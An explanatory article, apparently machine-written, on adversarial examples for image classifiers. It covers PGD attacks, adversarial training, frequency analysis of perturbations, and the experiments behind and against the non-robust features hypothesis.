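# Non-robust features and image frequencies as explanations of adversarial examples

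## What are adversarial examples, and what are the frequencies of an image?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "horse" or "truck". Today's classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled pictures, and on some standard tests of object recognition they do as well as people or better. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, while a person sees no relevant change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They added faint patterns to ordinary photographs, and AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled the altered pictures as ostriches. Many of the patterns also caused errors in networks they were not made for, an effect known as transfer.

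Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. One explanation is that models rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a tiny alteration can erase or reverse. A second, overlapping explanation is that these patterns lie at particular spatial frequencies, usually the high ones, which carry the finest detail. Testing either idea requires optimisation to find the perturbations and Fourier analysis to measure their frequencies.

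### The pictures and the models

Most of the experiments use one of two image collections. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. ImageNet, in its usual form, contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers normally resize and crop these photographs to 224 by 224 pixels.

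A convolutional network stacks many layers, each of which applies the same small learned filters at every position. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and uses attention to mix information from all the patches into the representation of each one. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, pairs an image network with a text network and labels an image by finding the caption that matches it best.

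### Attacks and budgets

To a computer, a CIFAR-10 picture $x$ is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. Image files store each number as a whole step from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation $\delta$ is another list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the first. If $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the loss, a measure of how badly the model's output fits that label, the attacker wants to solve

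$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y).$$

That is, the attacker looks for the perturbation no larger than $\epsilon$ that raises the loss most. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed a wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation that produces it. A fixed budget has since become the usual choice for benchmarks because it gives a single accuracy figure for comparing models.

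"Larger" needs a definition, and a norm supplies one. The two norms that matter here are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. An l-infinity budget of 8/255, common on CIFAR-10, lets an attacker change every value in the image at once by up to eight brightness steps, about 3% of the range. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. With an l2 budget of 0.5, also common on CIFAR-10, the attacker could change one value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over 2/255 each.

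An l-infinity budget is simple to convert to an l2 norm when every value changes by the full amount. On a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, changing each value by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$. The usual l-infinity budget on ImageNet is half as large, 4/255, but a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the l2 norm is about 6.1. Budgets quoted in different norms, or for different image sizes, are therefore hard to compare at a glance.

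*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain how such small changes can matter. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker changes each of $n$ values by $\epsilon$, raising it if its weight is positive and lowering it if its weight is negative. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, the model's score rises by $\epsilon m n$. This effect grows with $n$, while the l-infinity norm of the change stays at $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen this contrast on small pictures of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the model still classified about half of them correctly, while adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about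 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. This reasoning explains how many tiny changes can add up, but not why the model has the weights it does.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues turned their argument into a one-step attack. Today's standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats that step many times. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the reference method. PGD works as follows under an l-infinity budget.

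1. Start from a random perturbation inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every value in the picture. Its sign says whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Keep only the sign, and move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$, for example 2/255, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: if the total change to any value now exceeds $\epsilon$, set it back to the limit. In practice one also keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1.
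5. Go back to step 2, typically for 7 to 20 rounds in all, though some tests use 100.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$\delta^{t} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\!\left(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),\,y)\right).$$

The method is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss, which means it increases the loss itself. For an l2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection scales down the whole perturbation whenever its l2 norm exceeds the budget.

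PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, even though the perturbations lay far apart. This is good evidence, though not proof, that methods of this kind rarely miss a much worse perturbation. Benchmarks now tend to use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes modified versions of PGD.

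Standard training minimises the loss on unaltered pictures. Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big].$$

At each step, the trainer takes a batch of pictures, runs PGD against the current model, and updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. A classical theorem by Danskin shows that this procedure lowers the outer loss for smooth functions. Real networks don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the loss fell anyway. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computing time as an ordinary one.

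Adversarial training works, up to a point. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* that PGD at 8/255 reduces the accuracy of convolutional networks with standard training on CIFAR-10 to zero. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with standard training. Both figures have since risen. In a survey of the public leaderboard RobustBench, Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the best CIFAR-10 model has an accuracy of 93.6% on clean pictures and 75.28% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, and the strongest had an accuracy of 79.7%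 on clean pictures and 62.3% under attack at 4/255. Even the best defences still lose a good part of their accuracy to changes of a few brightness steps.

### Waves instead of pixels

A picture is a grid of brightness values, but it is also a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine. A pattern's spatial frequency is how quickly its brightness varies across the image. *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart Is Not the Contrast Sensitivity* gives the example of a beach, where low frequencies convey the boundary between sand and water, and high frequencies can represent the pole of a parasol several metres away.

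The two-dimensional Fourier transform computes how much of each wave a picture contains. For one colour channel of $M$ by $N$ pixels it is

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(m,n)\,e^{-j2\pi\left(\frac{um}{M}+\frac{vn}{N}\right)},$$

where $u$ and $v$ count the cycles that the wave completes down and across the picture, and $j$ is the square root of −1. In words: multiply the picture by the wave, pixel by pixel, and add up the products. Each result is a complex number. Its size is the amplitude, the strength of that wave, and its angle is the phase, which fixes where the crests fall. An inverse formula rebuilds the picture exactly, so the transform loses nothing.

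The cosine transform does a similar job with real numbers only. For a single row of $N$ pixels,

$$g[k]=\lambda_k\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n\cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N},\qquad \lambda_0=\sqrt{1/N},\quad \lambda_k=\sqrt{2/N}\ \text{for } k>0,$$

and for a picture one applies it along the rows and then along the columns. Researchers often use it on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as the JPEG format does, which gives 64 frequencies. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, number them from 0 to 63 and call everything up to 32 low.

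A row of four pixels shows what information the transforms give beyond the norms. One perturbation brightens all four pixels by 8/255, a second brightens two neighbours and darkens the next two, and a third alternates between brightening and darkening. The table gives all values in units of 1/255.

| Perturbation | l-infinity norm | l2 norm | Amplitude at 0 cycles | Amplitude at 1 cycle | Amplitude at 2 cycles |
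|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +8, +8, +8, +8 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| +8, +8, −8, −8 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 22.6 | 0 |
| +8, −8, +8, −8 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 32 |

A short calculation confirms the last entry. For two cycles in four pixels, the Fourier wave takes the values +1, −1, +1, −1. Its products with the alternating perturbation are all +8 and sum to 32, while its products with the uniform one alternate between +8 and −8 and sum to zero. Two cycles is the highest frequency four pixels can hold, because a pattern can't change faster than from one pixel to the next. (The transform has a fourth coefficient, at $u=3$, which for real-valued images mirrors the one at $u=1$.) So the two shifts have the same size under both norms, but the uniform shift lies entirely at frequency zero and the alternating shift at the highest frequency. Swapping the signs of the alternating row reverses its phase and leaves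 its amplitude at 32.

The cosine transform separates low from high frequencies slightly differently. It assigns about 85% of the alternating row's energy (its squared amplitude) to the highest frequency and the other 15% to the frequency $k=1$. Results from the two transforms broadly agree, but "high frequency" has a slightly different meaning in each.

A low-pass filter transforms the picture, sets every frequency above some cut-off to zero and transforms back, which leaves a blurred image. A high-pass filter keeps the fine detail and removes the rest. Chen and colleagues keep the frequencies inside a circle around frequency zero, while Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, keep those inside a square. Applying such a filter to the gradient inside PGD gives a band-limited attack, whose perturbation stays within a chosen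 range of frequencies. Under an l-infinity budget, it stays within that range only roughly because, as Maiya and colleagues point out, taking the sign of a filtered gradient turns smooth slopes into abrupt steps, and some low-frequency content leaks into the high frequencies. Their l2 version has no such leak.

Photographs have much more amplitude at low frequencies than at high ones. In natural scenes, amplitude falls roughly as $1/f^{\alpha}$, where $f$ is the frequency. *Nature in motion* puts $\alpha$ at about 1.2 on average, with a typical range of 0.8 to 1.6. At 1.2, a wave with ten times the frequency has about a sixteenth of the amplitude. Yin and colleagues therefore use "high" and "low" only in a relative sense. Random noise has equal strength at all frequencies, but it counts as high-frequency relative to a photograph, which has so little amplitude at high frequencies.

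Amplitude is only half of the description, though, and pictures with similar amplitudes can look quite different. *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* recalls an experiment that swapped amplitude and phase between medical images of fatty and of dense tissue. The visual after-effects that viewers experienced followed the phase. (The two kinds of image had similar amplitudes to begin with, so this was the expected result.)

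### Small, invisible, high-frequency

"Small", "invisible" and "high-frequency" describe different properties of a perturbation, although writers on adversarial examples often use the words as if each implied the others. A norm measures the perturbation's size, its visibility depends on the observer, and its spectrum shows which frequencies it contains.

The norm of a change does not determine whether people can see it. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that shifting or rotating a picture very slightly changes a great many pixel values, yet hardly anyone notices. The same perturbation is also easier to see on a flat patch of sky than on grass or gravel, because texture hides it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) corrects for this with a map of the smallest change the eye can detect at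 each place. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compared perturbations of 8/255 with ordinary edits, using a learned measure of the distance between images. The perturbations scored 0.067 on average, close to the 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and a careful viewer could see them in a minority of pictures.

Sometimes the change is large enough to obscure or alter what a person sees in the picture. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team, with GPT-4 as an additional rater, examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures that their best robust model misclassified under AutoAttack at 8/255. They judged 727 of them invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly showed its original class, and some of these clearly showed a different one. The study was small, and the human raters had an interest in the result. Still, such pictures are not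 adversarial examples by the definition given at the start, because a person does see a relevant change.

People can sometimes see an image's highest frequencies and miss its lowest. Human sensitivity to contrast is greatest at intermediate spatial frequencies and falls off on both sides, and *castleCSF*, a model of human contrast vision, includes this pattern. A faint, very broad wave can therefore escape notice just as a very fine one can. The relevant frequency for the eye is measured in cycles per degree of the visual field, so it depends on the size of the picture and the distance of the viewer. A picture 32 pixels wide holds at most 16 cycles across its width. If it is enlarged to fill eight degrees, its finest pattern has two cycles per degree, which the eye resolves easily.

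Maiya and colleagues call it a fallacy to conclude that perturbations must be high-frequency because people cannot see them. They argue that this belief took hold when blurring and JPEG compression had some early success as defences, mostly in experiments on CIFAR-10. On larger images, they produced low-frequency perturbations that they describe as imperceptible, and they show examples.

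## What is the non-robust features hypothesis, and what did its first experiments show?

The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues doesn't explain why a model has the weights it does. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the patterns attackers exploit help to predict the label. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns any pattern that raises accuracy, whether or not a person could see it. On this account, an adversarial perturbation changes real evidence about the label by weakening faint signs of the correct class and adding faint signs of another.

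The features hypothesis implies that a model could generalise very well and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, because the same patterns produce both effects. Many researchers at the time instead saw adversarial examples as aberrations, caused by overfitting to a limited training set or by the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. On that view, better-fitted models should eventually be free of them. The distinction between robust and non-robust features comes from an earlier paper by much the same MIT team, *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which used it to prove that accuracy and robustness can conflict.

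### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions are for a task with two classes, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. How furry an animal looks could be a feature, and so could a weighted sum of pixels whose weights look like static. To make features comparable, Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale each one to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

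A feature is useful if it correlates with the label. For some $\rho > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ \ge\ \rho .$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives an attack. For some $\gamma > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma .$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, for example all those with l2 norm at most 0.5. The infimum is the lowest value the attacker can reach, choosing a separate perturbation for each input. A useful non-robust feature satisfies the first condition, with $\rho$ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. Under attack, its average correlation with the label becomes negative, so it indicates the wrong class.

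A classifier in this framework adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight, and predicts the sign of the total. Deep networks fit this description if the features are the activations of the second-to-last layer, since the last layer is a linear classifier.

Neither formula includes human perception, so the paper's description of non-robust features as incomprehensible to people doesn't follow from the definitions. It is a further claim about what brittle patterns in photographs look like.

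### An example with two features

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, feature A and feature B. Feature A equals the label plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Feature B equals a tenth of the label plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. An attacker may shift each feature by up to 0.2, and the best shift is always towards the wrong class.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
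|---|---|---|
| Mean, times the label | 1 | 0.1 |
| Spread | 1 | 0.02 |
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy of its sign | 84.1% | 99.99997% |
| Usefulness after a shift of 0.2 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Accuracy after a shift of 0.2 | 78.8% | 0.00003% |

A feature's usefulness is its mean divided by its root mean square. This gives $1/\sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx 0.71$ for A and $0.1/\sqrt{0.1^2+0.02^2} \approx 0.98$ for B. Accuracy depends on how many standard deviations separate the mean from zero. The shift reduces this distance from 1 to 0.8 for A, so its accuracy drops only slightly, but it moves B's mean from 5 standard deviations on the right side of zero to 5 on the wrong side.

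Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived a formula that covers every feature of this kind. For a linear feature, which is a weighted sum of the inputs with weights $a$,

$$\text{robust usefulness} = \text{usefulness} - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

The numerator is the most that an attack of size 1 can change the weighted sum, and the denominator is the sum's typical size on real data. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, the penalty is 0.14 for A and 1.96 for B. A feature whose values are typically small is therefore fragile, even if it predicts well.

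A classifier can use both features. The best weights for unaltered data are each feature's mean divided by its squared spread, which gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 250. This classifier is almost never wrong on unaltered inputs. After the shift, A alone would still be right 79% of the time, but the classifier is right only about once in a million because A's weight is too small to offset B.

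Whether a feature is robust also depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker can shift each number by only 0.05, B still has a usefulness of 0.49 and an accuracy of 99.4%, so it counts as robust. It becomes non-robust once the budget exceeds 0.1.

Goh also found a gap in the definition. A feature can satisfy it by mixing a robust, useful part with a fragile, useless one. For example, a third number could be pure noise with a spread of 0.02. Multiplying it by 100 and adding it to A gives a mixture with a usefulness of about 0.41, all of it due to A, and a shift of 0.2 reverses the mixture's correlation with the label. The mixture meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, yet the data contain no fragile evidence about the label. Ilyas and colleagues accept the point, but argue that their experiments with relabelled pictures exclude such mixtures even though their definition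 does not.

### Removing the non-robust features from a training set

If the hypothesis is right, standard training on a dataset without useful non-robust features should produce a robust model. Nobody can list the features in a set of photographs and delete the non-robust ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. They write $g(x)$ for the activations of its second-to-last layer on input $x$, and treat these as the robust features of the image. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 as follows.

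1. Train a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, adversarially with an l2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training picture $x$ with label $y$, draw a second training picture at random, whatever its class.
3. Adjust the pixels of the second picture by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to minimise $\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$, where $x_r$ is the picture being adjusted. The robust network then represents $x_r$ much as it represents $x$.
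4. Store $x_r$ with the label $y$.

The random starting picture is meant to scramble everything the robust network ignores. Any non-robust patterns in it belong to a random class, so on average they carry no information about $y$. This works only if step 3 leaves those patterns unchanged, which the team had to assume.

To check whether any robustness came simply from using synthetic images, they built a second dataset in the same way but with a standard network instead of the robust one. They then trained new networks on both datasets with standard training and tested them on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. The last two columns give accuracy under l2 attacks.

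| Training | Unaltered pictures | Attack, budget 0.25 | Attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original data | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original data | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The first and third rows differ only in the pictures used for training, yet accuracy at the smaller budget rises from 4.5% to 48.2%. So standard training does not make networks this vulnerable on every dataset. A stronger attack, with up to 2,500 steps of PGD, lowered the higher accuracy by no more than two percentage points. The results also held for new networks whose architecture differed from the filter's, so it is unlikely that the pictures merely encode the filter's weights.

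Training on the robust dataset still falls well short of adversarial training. At a budget of 0.25, the new network reached 77.3% on the synthetic pictures it was trained on, 62.5% on unseen pictures put through the same procedure, and 48.3% on ordinary test pictures. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the shortfall comes partly from a failure to generalise and partly from the difference between synthetic and ordinary pictures. Starting step 3 from random noise instead of a photograph gave almost the same result at the smaller budget, but the control's accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 45.6%.

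However, the team had to train a robust network first, and they acknowledge that the procedure resembles distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The experiment shows that a new network can acquire robustness from pictures alone. It is weaker evidence that the original photographs contain two separable sets of features, because the robust network determined what was kept.

### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

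Removing non-robust features shows that they contribute to a network's vulnerability, but not that they help it classify new pictures. The network could be relying on flukes of its training set, which would be an ordinary defect. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built two more datasets in which only the non-robust features were meant to be useful on the test set.

They began with a standard network trained on the original pictures. For each picture $x$ they chose a target class $t$, then ran 100 steps of PGD to find

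$$x_{adv}=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\epsilon} L(x',t),$$

the nearby picture that the network most strongly classifies as $t$. They stored this picture with the label $t$. The budget on CIFAR-10 was an l2 norm of 0.5. To a person the result is a normal photograph of a horse with the label "ship". Finally they trained a new network from scratch on these pictures, and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

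In one dataset, the target was random. In the other, the target was always the next class in the list, so every horse was labeled "ship" and every ship "truck".

The random version tests whether perturbations contain general information about classes. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply to published comments on the work, describes what would happen if perturbations contained no such information. If the first network had given a large weight to a pattern that predicts nothing on natural images, an attack would exploit that pattern and the new network would learn it. The new network would then do no better than guessing on unaltered photographs.

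| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed-rule targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet groups 203 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes into nine, such as dog, bird and insect, and perturbations there were limited to an l2 norm of 3. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 classes, so a model that always answered "dog" would score about 58% if every class has the same number of test pictures. The new networks could not have learned to do this from their training labels, since random targets are evenly spread and the fixed rule gives the dogs another label. Still, the CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret.

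The result for random targets has another possible explanation, which the fixed rule was designed to rule out. An attack on a standard network may also change robust features slightly. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can change it by 0.1. If labels are assigned at random, the feature is uncorrelated with them at first, but the attack shifts each value slightly towards the assigned label and creates a correlation of about 0.1. A network could learn from this "leakage" and classify real cats and dogs without using any non-robust features. Under the fixed rule, every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat". The feature's correlation with the assigned label is then −1 before the attack and −0.9 after it, so a network that learned from it would classify real cats as dogs and real dogs as cats.

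The fixed-rule network could therefore learn the label "ship" from either the shape of a horse or the faint perturbation for "ship". On unaltered test pictures, shapes would lead it to the next class in the list, and the faint patterns learned from the perturbations would lead it to the true class. It gave the true class for 43.7% of the pictures and the next class for 16.2%, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the shapes, although many of its answers matched neither prediction.

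Repeating the experiment with a robust network as the source reversed the outcome. An attack within the budget changes few of that network's predictions, so it adds little that a new network could learn from. The new network gave the true class for only 5.8% of the test pictures and the next class for 65.5%. With random targets and a robust source, accuracy was only 25.2%, but this is still above the 10% expected from guessing, which is consistent with some leakage of robust features.

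The fixed-rule result is the strongest evidence in the paper. It also answers Goh's objection about mixed features, because an attack on a mixture would reverse only its useless part and leave the robust part paired with the wrong label. It is harder to infer from this result how much weight networks give to non-robust features in ordinary training, because PGD changes each picture until the source network strongly classifies it as the target, and this artificial signal may well be stronger than anything in a natural photograph.

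Ilyas and colleagues report accuracy at the end of training rather than at its best point, because the only validation pictures would have had the same wrong labels and could not be used to decide when to stop. They also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of test pictures for the same ten classes, in case years of reuse had made the original test set too easy. Accuracy there was 55% for random targets and 44% for the fixed rule.

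The effect also appears in medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five medical image datasets, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, with an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The new networks beat chance on all five. They reached 59.24% accuracy on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. The team did not report a fixed-rule version, so leakage may account for part of the effect.

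They also measured how much non-robust features add to the accuracy of a model that has all the other features. On PathMNIST, standard training gave an accuracy of 88.55%, and adversarial training 76.08%. When the team degraded the test images with blur, noise and similar corruptions, the adversarially trained network did better, with 45.78% against 24.89% for the standard one. In these data, non-robust features improve accuracy under familiar conditions, but models that rely on them do much worse when image quality changes.

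### Why perturbations would transfer

If non-robust features are properties of the data, two networks trained separately on similar pictures will tend to learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that alters those features should then mislead both networks. This is how the hypothesis accounts for transfer, which is hard to explain if each network's errors come from its own quirks.

The explanation can be tested, because some architectures should be better than others at learning the features a given source network uses. Ilyas and colleagues took the fixed-rule dataset, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50, and trained five architectures on it: VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50. Each architecture's accuracy on the true test labels measured how well it had learned the ResNet-50's non-robust features. The researchers then trained the same architectures normally on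 the original data and counted how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled them. The architectures that had learned more from the perturbations were also easier to fool. The same was true when an attack counted as successful only if the network gave the specific wrong answer the attacker had chosen.

Five architectures and one source network are a small sample. The hypothesis predicts the ordering, but general similarity between an architecture and the ResNet-50 could also produce it, so the ordering doesn't show which shared property matters.

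### Two ways of measuring a change

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case simple enough for proofs. Each class is a Gaussian cloud of points, one centred on $\mu$ and the other on $-\mu$, and both have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the points spread in each direction. Features A and B above are such a case, with $\mu=(1,\,0.1)$ and variances of 1 and 0.0004. Standard training estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ by maximum likelihood, and the classifier predicts

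$$\hat y=\mathrm{sign}\big(x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu\big).$$

The attacker's budget limits the l2 norm of a perturbation, which treats all directions alike. The Mahalanobis distance $\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$ instead measures a change in each direction in units of the data's spread in that direction. A shift of 0.2 uses the same amount of the attacker's budget along A as along B, but it is 0.2 spreads along A and 10 spreads along B, and the classifier's output depends on the number of spreads. A non-robust feature is a direction in which a perturbation with a small l2 norm has a large Mahalanobis distance.

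Their first theorem gives the damage an attacker can do to the standard classifier. It replaces the fixed budget with a penalty of strength $C$ on the size of the perturbation. The extra loss is then

$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\,\Sigma-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big(\frac{C\sigma_i}{C\sigma_i-1}\Big)^2-d,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and the $\sigma_i$ are the variances along the main axes of the cloud. For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when all the variances are equal, which makes the two measures agree up to a constant. With $C=2$ and two variances of 1, the formula gives 6. With variances of 1.4 and 0.6, which have the same total, it gives about 36. The paper describes vulnerability as arising "exactly" from the mismatch between the two measures. That is a little strong, since some extra loss remains even when they agree perfectly.

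A second theorem describes adversarial training in this setting, for small budgets and in a version of the problem where the budget holds on average rather than for every input. The estimated means stay correct, but the estimated covariance moves towards the identity matrix, which has equal spread in all directions. For a single direction, the estimated spread equals the true spread plus the typical shift that the attacker makes there. A budget of 0.28, the l2 norm of a shift of 0.2 in both A and B, may be larger than the theorem strictly covers, but it shows the effect. The estimated spread of A rises only from 1 to 1.07, while that of B rises from 0.02 to 0.29. The weights change from 1 and 250 to 0.87 and 1.16. The resulting classifier is right 87% of the time on unaltered inputs and 75% after a shift of 0.2 in both features, compared with almost 100% and almost 0% for the standard classifier.

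In this model, adversarial training lowers accuracy because it makes the classifier discount B, which is excellent evidence unless someone tampers with it. Ilyas and colleagues also show that this loss isn't inevitable, by giving an artificial dataset on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Adversarial training finds that classifier, whereas standard training finds a fragile one.

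The gradient of the classifier is the direction in input space that changes its output fastest. The third theorem shows that, in the worst case over possible means, this direction lies closer to the line between the two class centres after adversarial training than after standard training. For A and B, the angle falls from 84 to 48 degrees. This may explain why the gradients of robust image models look more like recognisable objects, a finding that matters for attribution methods.

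All three results are about linear classifiers and Gaussian data, so they cannot show that photographs have the same structure. They do make precise a sense in which vulnerability depends on a human choice. People decide that two pictures a small l2 distance apart should have the same label, and standard training does not impose this requirement on the network. The team also concludes that if a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its decisions can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people.

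### What the authors did not claim

Engstrom and colleagues claim that adversarial examples can arise from useful features, and do when researchers make them by standard methods. They explicitly reject the stronger claim suggested by the paper's title, that no adversarial example is a bug. Overfitting and high-dimensional geometry may produce some. The practical conclusion needs only the weaker claim, because fixing every such bug would still leave models that rely on fragile evidence.

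They also deny that the dataset is the only cause of vulnerability. Some models may not learn the non-robust features in their data, and some architectures may be unable to learn them. The results from the robust dataset contradict the narrower idea that a particular part of standard training, such as the optimiser or the ResNet design, makes models vulnerable whatever the data.

Ilyas and colleagues consider some older explanations compatible with their own. One is the theory that robust models need more training data than standard ones. Their hypothesis implies the same, since a model that must ignore non-robust features gets less information from each picture. They consider other explanations incomplete. Adversarial training produces reasonably robust networks, which doesn't fit arguments that high-dimensional geometry makes robustness impossible, and overfitting alone cannot explain why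 networks trained on wrongly labelled pictures do well on new pictures.

Later work disputes how much the hypothesis explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one trained model. *Natural Jammers* (2026) instead extends the hypothesis, looking for unaltered photographs on which non-robust features mislead standard models and robust models do better.

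## Are all adversarial examples made of non-robust features?

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the features hypothesis, each with a reply from the original team, Engstrom and colleagues.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that attacks can also exploit bugs, quirks of one trained network that reflect no pattern in the data. An ordinary attack only has to push one network $f$ towards a target class $t$. Nakkiran's attack must also leave ten other networks giving the correct label $y$. These have the same architecture and training data as $f$ but different random starting weights. The attack minimises

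$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y).$$

Real evidence for the target class would also change the outputs of the ten other networks, so the attack has to find a perturbation that affects only $f$. Nakkiran tested the resulting perturbations on a newly trained network outside the ensemble. He also used them to repeat the fixed-rule experiment, in which every CIFAR-10 picture is labeled as the next class in the list. The l-infinity budget was 8/255, and the l2 budget was 2.5, five times that of the original experiment.

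| Attack | Fools $f$ | Fools a fresh network | Network trained on the perturbed pictures gives the true class | Gives the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, l-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, l2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, l2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

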